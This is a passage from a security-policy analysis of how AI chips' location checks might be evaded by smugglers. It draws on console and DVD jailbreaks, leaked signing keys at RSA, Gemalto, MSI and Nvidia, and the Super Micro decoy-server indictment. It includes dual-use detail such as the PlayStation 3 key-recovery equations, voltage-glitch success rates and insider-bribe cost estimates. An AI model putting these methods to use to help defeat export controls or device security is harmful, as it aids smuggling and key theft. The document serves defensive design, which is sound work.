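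Miners could also experiment in private. They could tell at once from the hash rate whether a setting worked, and a failed attempt lost them a few minutes of mining. A smuggler could practice against a landmark they had built, but a failed attempt against the real one leaves a record with the verifier. The verifier can also tighten its rules without waiting for owners to install anything.

These advantages disappear when a verifier relies on evidence that the GPU doesn't sign. If the host answers the timed pings, for example, the evader only has to make the host look right, much as miners used a dummy plug to imitate a monitor. The Lite Hash Rate precedent is more directly relevant to proposals that would slow a chip down based on how its owner uses it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest measuring usage in several ways to make tampering harder, and say that ways of circumventing such throttling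 on current chips need further study. Nvidia's layered checks offer some support for this approach, since they made the mistakenly released driver awkward to use in large rigs, although individual owners got past them cheaply.

Release mistakes are just as dangerous for location verification. One wrongly signed file undid the RTX 3060's limit, and no repair reached the cards already sold. With AI chips, a landmark could refuse replies from chips running the faulty version, if the file hadn't exposed the device key. A chip that runs on offline licences might have no such protection, because an owner who loaded a signed test version without the licence check would never need to contact the regulator again.

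The incentives to defeat Lite Hash Rate apply only partly to chip smuggling. A loss of a few hundred dollars per card was enough to attract the developers of NBMiner, T-Rex, NiceHash and Kryptex, which announced its own full unlock soon after NiceHash. A smuggler might gain thousands of dollars per chip. But there were far more miners than there are chip smugglers, and NiceHash could advertise its product openly. Anyone selling a tool to defeat export controls would risk prosecution, and black-market buyers would have trouble telling a working tool from a fake like Sergey's.

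Once an unlock existed, miners could apply it to any number of cards by downloading a program. Hardware attacks on device keys don't spread this way, because someone has to repeat the work on every chip. A software flaw that let any owner copy a GPU's key would spread the way the unlock did. It would also stay useful for longer, because demand for smuggled AI chips has no scheduled end, whereas Ethereum mining ended four months after the full unlock.

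Nvidia's signatures survived, but this is only weak evidence that they were strong, because miners had easier ways to get what they wanted and so had little reason to attack the signatures. A smuggler facing a well-designed location check would have fewer alternatives.

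## The historical record: region locks, copy protection and game consoles

Nvidia's mining limiter lasted less than two years and applied to one company's cards. DVDs and game consoles provide a longer record, covering three decades and several manufacturers. As in chip smuggling, the attacker owned the device and could work on it for as long as necessary.

| System | Launch | First public break | Method | Spread by software? | Maker's response |
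|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD region codes | Late 1996 | Late 1990s, exact date unclear | Hidden menus and altered player firmware | Yes | Discs that would not play on region-free players |
| DVD encryption | Late 1996 | October 1999 | Key taken from a software player | Yes | Lawsuits |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2006 | Altered firmware in the disc drive | Partly, since owners had to reprogram each drive | Updates, fuses against downgrades, online bans |
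| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | USB device that exploited a software flaw | Yes, with a USB device | Updates, required for online play |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Early 2026 | Two voltage faults during start-up | No | No repair possible for the 2013 model |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | Flaw in permanent boot code | Yes, with a USB cable | Corrected chips in new consoles, online bans |

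How long a device took to break depends on what counts as a break. *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) lists 13 devices, and the median for the 12 with a known time is roughly three months. It gives 12 months for the Xbox 360, which is how long outsiders took to run their own programs on it. Pirates were already playing copied discs by then, because they had altered the firmware of the disc drive, a separate component that the console relied on to recognise genuine discs.

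### DVD: a region lock without a location check

Film studios divided the world into six DVD regions so that they could release and price films separately in each. Every disc lists the regions where it may play, and the factory stores a region number in each player. If the player's region isn't on the disc's list, the disc won't play.

The player does not measure its location, so an American player will play American discs in Germany. Owners could often change the stored region number through a hidden menu, using remote-control codes that circulated on the web. Manufacturers had little reason to remove these menus, because a player that accepted any disc was easier to sell.

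In 2000 studios began releasing discs with a program that read the player's region number and stopped playback if the player was set to accept every region. Owners got round this by setting the player to the disc's region by hand. An AI chip that only reported a stored country code would be about as easy to fool.

DVD encryption failed for a different reason. Each manufacturer had its own player keys, and every disc carried about 400 encrypted copies of the key to its contents, one for each player key. If a player key leaked, studios could leave its copy off future discs. In 1999 programmers recovered a player key that the maker of a software player had not hidden properly, and released DeCSS, a program that decrypted films. Within weeks Frank Stevenson published an analysis showing that the cipher was so weak that a home computer could work out other player keys. Withdrawing the leaked key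 would therefore have achieved little, and the studios could not change discs they had already sold.

### PlayStation 3: one repeated number

Sony's PlayStation 3 (PS3) had much stronger cryptography, but Sony used it incorrectly. Sony signed the console's software with private keys, and in December 2010 members of the hacking group fail0verflow showed how to calculate them (bushing, marcan et al., *Console Hacking 2010*, 2010).

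Each signature consists of two numbers, *R* and *S*. To make one, the signer picks a fresh random number *m*, derives *R* from it, and calculates

*S* = (*e* + *kR*) / *m*

where *e* is the fingerprint of the file and *k* is the private key. An outsider knows *e*, *R* and *S*, but a single equation isn't enough to find both *m* and *k*. Sony used the same *m* every time. Two signed files then give two equations with the same two unknowns, and the solution is

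*m* = (*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>2</sub>) / (*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub>)

*k* = (*mS*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>) / *R*

Suppose *R* is 3, the fingerprints are 7 and 13, and the values of *S* are 11 and 14. Then *m* is −6 / −3 = 2, and *k* is (22 − 7) / 3 = 5. The real calculation uses enormous numbers and keeps only remainders after division, but the steps are the same.

Anyone with these keys could sign software that every PS3 accepted as Sony's. The group lacked the keys for some layers, including the one for games, but pirates didn't need them because the USB device sold since August already let them run copied games from the hard drive. In *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), a transcript of the Chaos Communication Congress talk, one speaker said that breaking 20% of the security gave pirates 100% of what Sony wanted to prevent. A smuggler likewise needs to defeat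 only the part of a GPU's security that reveals its location.

Sony's attempt to block old software also failed. The console read its early start-up software from storage twice, first to run it and then to check its version. An attacker with extra hardware could supply an old version for the first read and the current one for the second. Nobody has reported this flaw in an H100, but the host supplies much of the GPU's firmware, so the GPU has to measure the same copy it runs.

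### The Switch and the Xbox One

Security on both the Nintendo Switch and the Xbox One failed in boot code that no update can change, after less than 14 months on the Switch and more than 12 years on the Xbox One.

The flaw that Temkin reported in Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor let people bypass the Switch's security. It was in a rescue mode that let a computer load software over USB. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* calls the bug so obvious that several people had found it independently. To exploit it, an owner needed only a computer, a USB cable and a piece of wire. The processor had a mechanism for correcting its boot code, but a fuse burned during manufacture blocked later corrections.

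Giving each device its own key would not have limited the harm from this flaw, because any owner could have used the flaw to read out their device's key. The same would be true of AI chips if their boot code had a comparable flaw.

Microsoft designed the Xbox One to withstand physical attacks by its owner. The design treats everything the processor reads from storage, and even from its own memory chips, as untrustworthy (Chen, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, 2019). According to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the software layers also have separate, changing keys, so breaking one version does not let an attacker decrypt the next. The permanent boot code was the one critical part without that protection.

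Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, broke the Xbox One's security by disturbing the processor's power supply twice during start-up. The first fault disabled memory protection, and the second diverted the processor to the attacker's code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* puts the chance of success at about 1% for each fault, or one in 10,000 for both. Finding the right settings took millions of runs. The attack also needs several hardware modifications and works only on the 2013 model, according to Pure Xbox (2026).

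A success rate of one in 10,000 can be practical because a machine can make the attempts automatically. If each attempt took a second, a console would take under three hours on average. A similar attack on 900 GPUs would take one machine about 104 days, or ten machines about ten days. If each restart took a minute, one machine would need about 17 years for the 900 GPUs. These times exclude preparing each chip, and nobody has shown that the method would work on a data-centre GPU.

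### One break for all devices, or one break per device

The Xbox One attack is a break per device, because someone has to repeat the physical work on every console. DeCSS was a break for all devices, since anyone could download it. If a break costs *F* to find and *c* to repeat, using it on *n* devices costs

*F* + *nc*

For DeCSS, *c* was practically zero. For the Switch, it was the price of a cable, plus a few minutes. Suppose it costs $2 million to find a break for an AI chip, and a smuggler earns an extra $15,000 for each chip that evades the location check. If the break costs nothing to repeat, it pays for itself after 134 chips. If repeating it costs $10,000 per chip, it pays for itself after 400, and at $15,000 or more per chip, the smuggler never recovers the money.

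A break tends to become easier to repeat after its discovery. According to Steil, hackers usually worked out a method in the open, and companies then turned it into modchips, small add-on circuits that owners could buy. But with the PS3, a company sold its USB device first, and hobbyists then copied the method onto other devices. The Switch 2 launched in June 2025 and, judging by the title of Harper (2026), *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*, already has a break that needs no modchip.

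*TID-220*, from the security organisation MITRE, warns that if attackers obtain a secret that many devices share and the maker can't replace it, users may have to take those devices out of service.

Sony may face this problem with the PlayStation 5. Around the end of 2025, what appeared to be keys from the console's boot code were posted online. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that Sony can change them only in consoles it has not yet made. That article and TechSpot both rely on the website The CyberSec Guru, so they count as one source. If genuine, the keys would let outsiders decrypt and study the next stage of start-up software, but would not by themselves let anyone run unauthorised programs.

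In September 2026 hackers released Relapse, a software jailbreak that works on almost every version of the PlayStation 5's firmware, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). It is unclear whether the leaked keys helped.

### What makers could do after a break

Access to online services gave makers one form of control over consoles they had already sold. Microsoft uses Xbox Live to identify consoles that owners have altered to play pirated games, according to MESA, a media trade association. After the Switch flaw became public, Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted that Nintendo might be able to detect hacked consoles and block them from online play.

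Banning consoles from online services worked less well against owners who were careful or didn't want to play online. A banned console could still run copied games. A careful Switch owner could start Linux from a memory card without changing the internal storage. According to fail0verflow, no existing software could detect this, so the console would look normal the next time it went online.

Some owners of banned Xbox 360s got back online by installing identity keys copied from consoles that Microsoft had not banned. This is a precedent for identity transplant on a consumer system. It worked because Xbox Live identified each console by its key and could not independently check which machine held it.

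Verifiers of chip location have one advantage over console makers, because an AI chip that does not respond is itself a reason to investigate. Console makers could infer nothing from a console that never connected, since many households had no reason to connect one. The location check only has to reveal that a chip is missing, not stop it from computing. However, a copied identity would defeat the check, just as copied keys defeated Microsoft's bans.

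### How much attackers wanted to succeed

The PS3 lasted almost four years, but this may have had more to do with hackers' interest than with Sony's security. Sony originally let owners install Linux. In September 2009 it launched a slimmer model without this option, and in April 2010 it removed the option from older consoles whose owners installed an update. The USB device appeared that August, about 11 months after the slim model. Steil argues that hackers mostly wanted to run their own software, and that they might never have broken the PS3's security if Sony had kept Linux.

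Several commenters on Steil's article disagreed. One, who claimed to have developed a hack, wrote that most console hacks were for piracy and that talk of hobby software was often a cover. Motives are hard for outsiders to establish, and hobbyists and pirates used each other's work. But the argument that hobbyists matter also fits the Xbox One. Commenters on Hacker News point out that Microsoft offered an official mode for running one's own programs and that many of the console's games also came out on PC. The Xbox One may therefore have gone unbroken for 12 years partly because demand for a break was weak, as well as because it was well engineered.

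The same caution applies to the H100, which has been on sale since 2022. Its resistance is better measured from the day a location check becomes compulsory and gives people a reason to copy the chip's identity.

Only some owners use a break, even a popular one. By late 2010 about a million people used the Homebrew Channel, a free program for running unofficial software on the Nintendo Wii, although bushing and colleagues estimated that 30 million of the 73 million Wiis sold had a vulnerable boot program. A console maker may be able to tolerate a break that 1% of owners use. Chip smugglers are also a minority of owners, but nearly all of them would use a working break.

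### Would AI chips hold out longer?

AI chips are much scarcer and far more expensive than consoles. A hobbyist can buy several old consoles and ruin a few, but will rarely have an H100 to experiment on. This rules out most of the people who broke consoles. The remaining attackers include companies and governments that can pay for a laboratory and professional staff, and would recover the cost over thousands of chips. We therefore can't infer much from Steil's record of hobbyists about how long a well-funded attacker would need.

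AI is also reducing the work needed to find flaws. According to Harper, the hacker who released the software break for the Switch 2 in October 2026 used OpenAI's Codex agent and tested on an original Switch. Mirchandani (2026) cautions in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* that the result is not a one-click hack. Even so, the break came about 16 months after launch, and most of the times in the table predate such tools. Searching for a similar flaw in a GPU would probably take fewer experts now than in 2018.

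Smugglers are less likely than console hackers to share what they find. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) explains that breaking a console's copy protection is generally illegal in the United States. Hackers still publish their work under pseudonyms and compete for credit. A smuggler who publishes a method helps competitors and alerts the manufacturer. If smugglers keep their methods secret, each group might have to find its own, which would limit the number of chips that any one discovery exposes.

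Defenders are also worse off when attackers keep a break secret. Nintendo issued nine updates for the Wii in three years, and a Chaos Communication Congress transcript says that eight of them mainly patched vulnerabilities. Nintendo could do this because hackers had shown it what to fix. A verifier who never hears about a break can't reject the affected firmware or revoke the copied keys, so a secret break might stay useful for years.

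The lock also only needs to last as long as the chip is worth smuggling. If that is five years, a lock that failed as quickly as the Switch's would protect the first chips sold for less than a quarter of that time, while one as durable as the 2013 Xbox One's would protect them for the full five years. Chips sold later get less protection from the same lock, because a break exposes every chip with the flaw on the same day; a Switch bought in March 2018, for example, was protected for only about a month.

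### Famous breaks and forgotten locks

A list of well-known breaks exaggerates how often locks fail, because people write about the locks that hackers defeat, while hackers and historians ignore those on unpopular devices. Every system in Steil's table had been broken by 2010.

Looking at every major console in a generation reduces this bias. Among those launched in 2005 and 2006, the Wii lasted about a month before it was broken, the Xbox 360 less than a year and the PS3 almost four years. Chen says that hackers had modified every console before the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 to allow piracy. Chen counted both as unbroken in 2019, but Kotaku dates the PlayStation 4's jailbreak to 2016. Even for these well-known consoles, the figures depend on what each source counts as broken.

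Breaks that are kept secret bias the record the other way. At least one group besides Temkin's and fail0verflow knew about the Switch flaw before it became public and planned to sell access to it. The dates in the table therefore show when the public learned of each break, which may be well after someone first used it.

*SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) traces well-known modchip attacks to implementation errors and poor security architecture; weak mathematics was not usually the cause. A careful review could have caught Sony's repeated random number and the Tegra X1's faulty USB code. The later Xbox One models, the S and X, still have no known break of this kind, so a manufacturer that plans for a hostile owner from the start can do much better than the median of three months.

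## Security breaches: stolen keys and insiders at manufacturers

An evader who can't extract a key from a chip could defeat a location check without opening the GPU by copying the right file from the manufacturer that issued the key, or by bribing an employee to copy it. There is no public record of such a theft from the systems that issue Nvidia's GPU identities. However, intruders have stolen comparable secrets from other manufacturers, and a 2022 breach of Nvidia exposed a different kind of signing key.

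### How a chip gets its identity

Manufacturers differ in the details, but provisioning generally has five steps:

1. A circuit inside the chip, or a computer at the factory, generates a secret random number.
2. The chip stores the number in its fuses, and the factory disables any test circuit that could read it back.
3. The chip calculates the matching public key, and the factory's test equipment sends this to a signing server in a certificate request.
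4. The server signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The factory stores the certificate with the chip and sends a record to the manufacturer.

If the chip generates its own secret number, that number never has to exist anywhere else. If a factory computer generates it, copies could remain on that computer, in its backups or in the test equipment's logs. Several companies may have access to these copies, because Nvidia designs its chips but pays contractors to make, package and test them.

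The certificate request is a weak point in either case. The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, notes in a draft specification that the standard request doesn't prove which device sent it. A factory employee might therefore generate a key on a laptop and request a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. The project proposes that the device sign the request with a key that already has a certificate, but a new chip has no such key.

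Nvidia has made little public about how its GPUs get their device keys. Gu and colleagues traced the device key back to the factory but did not establish whether it originates inside the chip. For the switches that connect its newer GPUs, Nvidia says identity keys are "only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves". That suggests the company keeps no copies, but it doesn't explain how the keys get into the hardware.

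Nvidia has published more about its switch trays, the units in a rack that hold these switches. Nvidia says it manages a root authority centrally and keeps a second authority at its headquarters. Below them, each manufacturing facility has several authorities that certify devices directly. A separate company makes the tray's security chip and certifies another of its keys. For one model of tray, Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page lists four factory-level authorities, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. If Nvidia provisions GPUs similarly, the signing keys closest to the production line are held in many more places than the root key.

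### Three kinds of stolen key

The consequences of a theft depend on which kind of key the thief gets.

| Stolen secret | What an evader could do | Would a registry of public keys help? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device keys | Imitate particular chips | No, because it lists those keys as genuine | Replace the chips |
| A key that signs certificates | Invent any number of chips | Yes, because the invented keys are not in it | Set up a new authority and certify honest chips again |
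| A key that signs firmware | Make chips run altered firmware | Not directly | Make every chip reject the stolen key, if the hardware allows it |

If a verifier relies on certificates alone, the theft of a certificate-signing key is the most serious of the three. The evader can invent identities that all pass the full certificate check, without having to buy a chip, open it or risk ruining it. A manufacturer can list the chips affected by a theft of device keys, but nobody knows how many identities a thief has created with a stolen signing key.

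A registry blocks invented identities only if its entries come from a reliable source. Suppose a front company with a stolen signing key buys 900 GPUs, ships them to Shenzhen and sets up one server in Singapore with 900 invented identities. If the registry accepts any chip that presents a valid certificate at its first check-in, the server can enrol all 900 identities. If the registry gets its public keys from production records, the landmark server will reject the invented identities. A registry that holds only serial numbers would be less useful, because the company could issue a certificate that pairs a real chip's number with a new key.

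If the registry is sound, stolen device keys become the greater danger, because each one matches a real entry. A stolen firmware-signing key might have the same effect. Its holder could write firmware that makes SEC2, the security processor with access to the device key, send that key to a proxy. Nvidia has not published enough to show whether SEC2's firmware can read the key. If it can, a smuggler could copy the key of every chip in a shipment by loading this firmware onto them.

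Nvidia also uses keys to sign its reference values, the list of firmware fingerprints that a verifier should accept. Someone who stole such a key could add altered firmware to the list. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* page shows a certificate for one of these keys, used for a network card. The certificate is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039, much longer than most AI chips will be worth smuggling.

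### RSA and Gemalto: secrets with more than one copy

The closest precedent for a bulk theft of device keys is the March 2011 breach of RSA, an American security company. RSA sold SecurID tokens, small fobs that display a changing login code. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed. RSA kept the seeds on a single server it called the "seed warehouse", according to an extract from WIRED's account on HITB. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* describes how intruders spent nine hours copying seeds from that server.

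A token's seed can't be changed, so RSA had to replace the tokens. Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* reported that RSA started with defence companies, after attacks on Lockheed Martin and other contractors. According to Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach*, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Lockheed blamed the attacks on Chinese intelligence agencies using the stolen seeds, but former RSA executives say there is no evidence for this.

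In February 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents describing an NSA operation with its British counterpart, GCHQ, to steal keys from Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards. The keys encrypt calls between phones and mobile networks. Business Insider's *The NSA and Britain's intelligence network hacked the largest SIM card maker* reports that the documents recorded millions of stolen keys in three months of 2010.

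Gemalto (2015) published its findings six days after the story appeared. It had detected two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 and thought the operation had probably happened. But it said the intruders reached only its office network, where it stored no SIM keys, and denied that they could have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also noted that SIM suppliers accounted for only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one of the leaked tables. Gemalto had a strong commercial reason to reassure customers, and it took only six days to investigate events five years old. Still, its explanation that the agencies intercepted keys on their way to mobile operators is plausible. The agencies got nothing from Pakistani networks, which received their keys through Gemalto's secure transfer system.

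In both cases, intruders exploited a design that required copies of the secret. A login server needs a token's seed to check its codes, and a mobile operator needs the key in each SIM card. By contrast, a verifier can check a GPU's signature with only the public key, so Nvidia doesn't need to keep the devices' private keys or send them to anyone. If it does neither, there is no central store of keys for intruders to steal.

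### PKfail and other leaked firmware keys

Carelessness caused PKfail, a flaw that the security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024. Personal computers have a Platform Key, which is used to control what software may run at start-up, a protection called secure boot. The firmware company AMI supplied computer makers with test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST", but many makers did not replace them as they were supposed to. One of the private keys leaked in 2023, so anyone who found it could bypass secure boot on machines that used it.

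Binarly estimated that about 10% of firmware contained an untrusted key. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that owners then uploaded 10,095 firmware images to Binarly's checking service, and 791 of them, about 8%, contained such a key. The leaked key was the most common, with 230 cases. They came from products as varied as medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. These percentages depend on which firmware Binarly had collected or owners chose to upload, so the share of all computers with an untrusted key could be quite different.

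An owner can replace a Platform Key, and CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, points to a tool for doing so. Other leaks involved keys that can't be replaced. Intel's Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware against a key whose fingerprint the manufacturer has fused into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, describe three leaks of Boot Guard private keys:

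- In October 2022 someone posted five on GitHub, in a collection of firmware source code. It is unclear whether this was a mistake or an attack.
- In April 2023 a ransomware gang stole four from the computer maker MSI, affecting 116 devices. It also took 27 other keys that sign firmware for 57 products.
- In early 2025 two turned up unencrypted inside a firmware update for computers made by Clevo.

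Firmware released in 2025 still relied on keys from the earlier leaks. The Clevo keys also worked on devices sold by Gigabyte, so one company's mistake exposed another company's customers. For GPUs, the equivalent would be a board maker or contractor leaking a key that Nvidia itself had protected well.

### The 2022 theft from Nvidia

Lapsus$, the group that demanded an end to Nvidia's mining limit, said it had stolen a terabyte of the company's data in February 2022. It published about 20 gigabytes, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. The files included two certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Criminals were signing malware with them within days, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*.

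The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* explains that Windows still accepted drivers signed with certificates from before 29 July 2015, so that old devices would keep working. All the malware found by then used the older certificate. An expiry date only helps if the verifier enforces it, and a GPU checking firmware at start-up probably has no reliable way to know the date.

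Windows treated drivers signed with these keys as coming from Nvidia. The keys could not be used to certify a GPU, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained one that could. The first GPUs with confidential computing, the H100s, went on sale later that year, so the thieves can't have taken the device keys of chips that Nvidia hadn't made yet. But outsiders can't tell what was in the unpublished 98% of the data.

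The known culprits in the Nvidia breach were intruders. In August 2023 a British court convicted two teenagers of offences that included hacking and blackmailing the company. The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023) reports that a judge later placed one of them in a secure hospital. The convictions don't rule out inside help. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) found that Lapsus$, which had eight to ten known members, used a public Telegram channel to recruit insiders at the companies it targeted. The Board received no evidence that the group had state ties.

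### Generating keys inside the chip

Generating each key inside the chip would have prevented a theft like RSA's, but it makes security depend on the chip's random numbers. In 2017 researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and elsewhere disclosed that security chips made by Infineon, a German company, chose the secret primes behind their keys from too small a set. Anyone with a card's public key could recognise the pattern and, for common key lengths, calculate the private key. Estonia had to suspend certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. The cause was bad design rather than theft, as with the repeated number in the PlayStation 3's signatures. A public list of GPUs' public keys would help an evader exploit a similar flaw, but it would also help independent researchers find it first.

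Generating keys on the chip doesn't protect the keys that sign certificates and firmware. A manufacturer can keep those signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request but doesn't release its key. If Clevo's and MSI's private keys had existed only inside such modules, they could not have leaked the way they did.

A module can also require several employees, for example three out of five, to approve before it signs. This suits a root authority or a new firmware release, which need few signatures, but not a factory that makes 10,000 chips a day and needs a certificate about every nine seconds. Staff could instead approve a daily quota. But if they allowed 10,000 certificates and only 9,500 chips passed their tests, a dishonest operator could use the other 500 for chips that don't exist unless someone compared the totals.

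### Public logs and separate keys

A certificate log would let outsiders make that comparison. The manufacturer adds every certificate to a public list, and each new entry changes a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list. Outsiders who keep old fingerprints can detect any attempt to remove or rewrite an entry. Google Chrome has required this kind of logging for new website certificates since 2018.

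For AI chips, landmarks would reject any certificate missing from the log. A thief who used a stolen signing key to certify fake chips would then have to add their certificates to the log, where an auditor could notice 1,000,900 certificates for a production run of one million chips. However, the auditor would need an independent count of the chips, and Nvidia might not want competitors to see how many it makes. The log also can't be used to detect a copied device key, because the copy uses the original's certificate.

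Separate signing keys for each factory or batch limit the damage from one theft. If 20 authorities evenly split the work of certifying a million chips, cancelling one affects 50,000 chips instead of the full million. Matrosov and Pagani point out that more keys are harder to track and secure. They found six different Platform Keys in Acer's firmware and 154 in Lenovo's. Splitting keys also achieves little if they are all kept in the same place, as they were at MSI, which lost 27 at once.

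The Open Compute Project offers another safeguard, which lets whoever receives a device check the manufacturer's certificate once and then issue their own. If a thief later steals the manufacturer's signing key, devices that already have the second certificate are unaffected. The recipient can also add a fresh random number to the device's fuses. This changes the derived identity key, so a secret copied at the factory is no longer enough to derive it. In export control, the exporter or regulator would have to take these steps before delivery, because the buyer may be the one evading the controls.

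Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that customers can add their own certificates to its ConnectX-8 network card. Nvidia currently supports only its own certificates for the external security controllers in its switch systems.

### Bribes, spies and court orders

Recruiting an insider could be cheaper than attacking chips. Lapsus$ paid up to $20,000 a week for access to the portals that phone companies use to manage SIM cards, according to CPO Magazine. At that rate, a year's bribes would cost $1.04 million. If each undetected chip earned a smuggler an extra $15,000, 70 chips would pay for the bribes. Someone who can issue GPU identities would probably demand more, since the theft could lead to prison and the employer would have few suspects.

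A state can also identify likely recruits by spying on them. Statewatch's *The Great SIM Heist* quotes The Intercept's report that the agencies searched the email and Facebook accounts of engineers at SIM makers and phone companies to find people with access to key systems. China could use similar methods against Nvidia's staff anywhere and put legal pressure on employees or contractors within its borders. Requiring approval from people in several countries would make both harder.

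That safeguard fails if a government orders the company itself to sign something, because the company can tell all the approvers to cooperate. In February 2016, an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, which would have required Apple to sign special software. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped it the next month after unlocking the phone another way. The United States has no reason to help smugglers evade its own export controls, but foreign customers may worry about what else Nvidia could be ordered to sign. A public log of firmware fingerprints would at least make a special version visible, provided that the chips could run only firmware listed in it.

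Secretly stealing keys could be more useful to a state than ordering a manufacturer to cooperate, because the victim may not understand what happened for years. Gemalto noticed intruders in 2010 but could not identify them, and connected them to the NSA and GCHQ only after the leak in 2015. A similar delay at Nvidia could last most of a chip's useful life.

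## Court cases: decoy servers, swapped labels and substituted chips

Smugglers have had little need for stolen keys so far, because the people checking exported chips have mostly looked at paperwork, boxes and serial numbers. The most detailed account of an attempt to deceive them comes from a criminal case in New York. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. One of them has pleaded guilty, but the prosecutors' account has not yet been tested at trial.

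### The Super Micro indictment

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who was then a senior vice president and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the case, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men directed a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers often travelled from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If each server had eight GPUs and cost $300,000,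 that would be 1,700 servers and 13,600 GPUs.

The men allegedly had to evade Super Micro's own compliance team as well as the government. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment, describes how the team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of controlling what auditors could see, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

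Prosecutors say the defendants also used thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers as decoys. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025, when the real servers were already in China. The defendants allegedly reused some replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and repacked them in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

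The Justice Department describes the December staging as an "attempt" to pass the inspection and does not say whether the inspectors were fooled. The case is therefore better evidence of what smugglers expected to work than of what worked. Still, if the defendants did reuse the replicas, the company's August audit had probably not exposed them as fakes.

### What the court has and has not established

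Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket, as reported in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He admitted four counts. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists three of them: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) identifies the fourth as obstruction of justice.

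Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, and expects Sun to be sentenced in September 2027. Börse Express' *Super Micro Computer Aktie* (2026) gave 2 November 2026 as the start of Liaw's trial. Patel reports that the court later moved it to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

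Sun's plea establishes his guilt on those four counts but does not prove every detail in the indictment. The claims about Liaw and Chang remain accusations.

### Cases that did not need decoys

Smugglers need decoys only if someone inspects the place where the chips are supposed to be. In another case from March 2026, prosecutors accused three men of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The alleged plan relied on routing the chips through a permitted country, and the department does not mention a warehouse stocked with decoys there.

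Smugglers can also use false labels to disguise real chips. In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors alleged that workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan, before export. A location check could have flagged a problem only later, when chips that Nvidia had sold never reported their locations.

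### What a decoy would need to pass a signed challenge

An inspector who checks a serial-number sticker against a list learns that someone has attached the right number to the object, but not that the object is the right server. The replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed a signed challenge, whatever labels they carried, because they had no working processor to sign a response.

To pass, an evader would have to leave something that can sign at the site. This could be a working chip, a component that carries the missing chip's identity, or a computer with a copied key. The table compares these with two cheaper decoys, assuming that the registry holds each chip's public key and that the inspector's power-on test checks only whether a machine runs.

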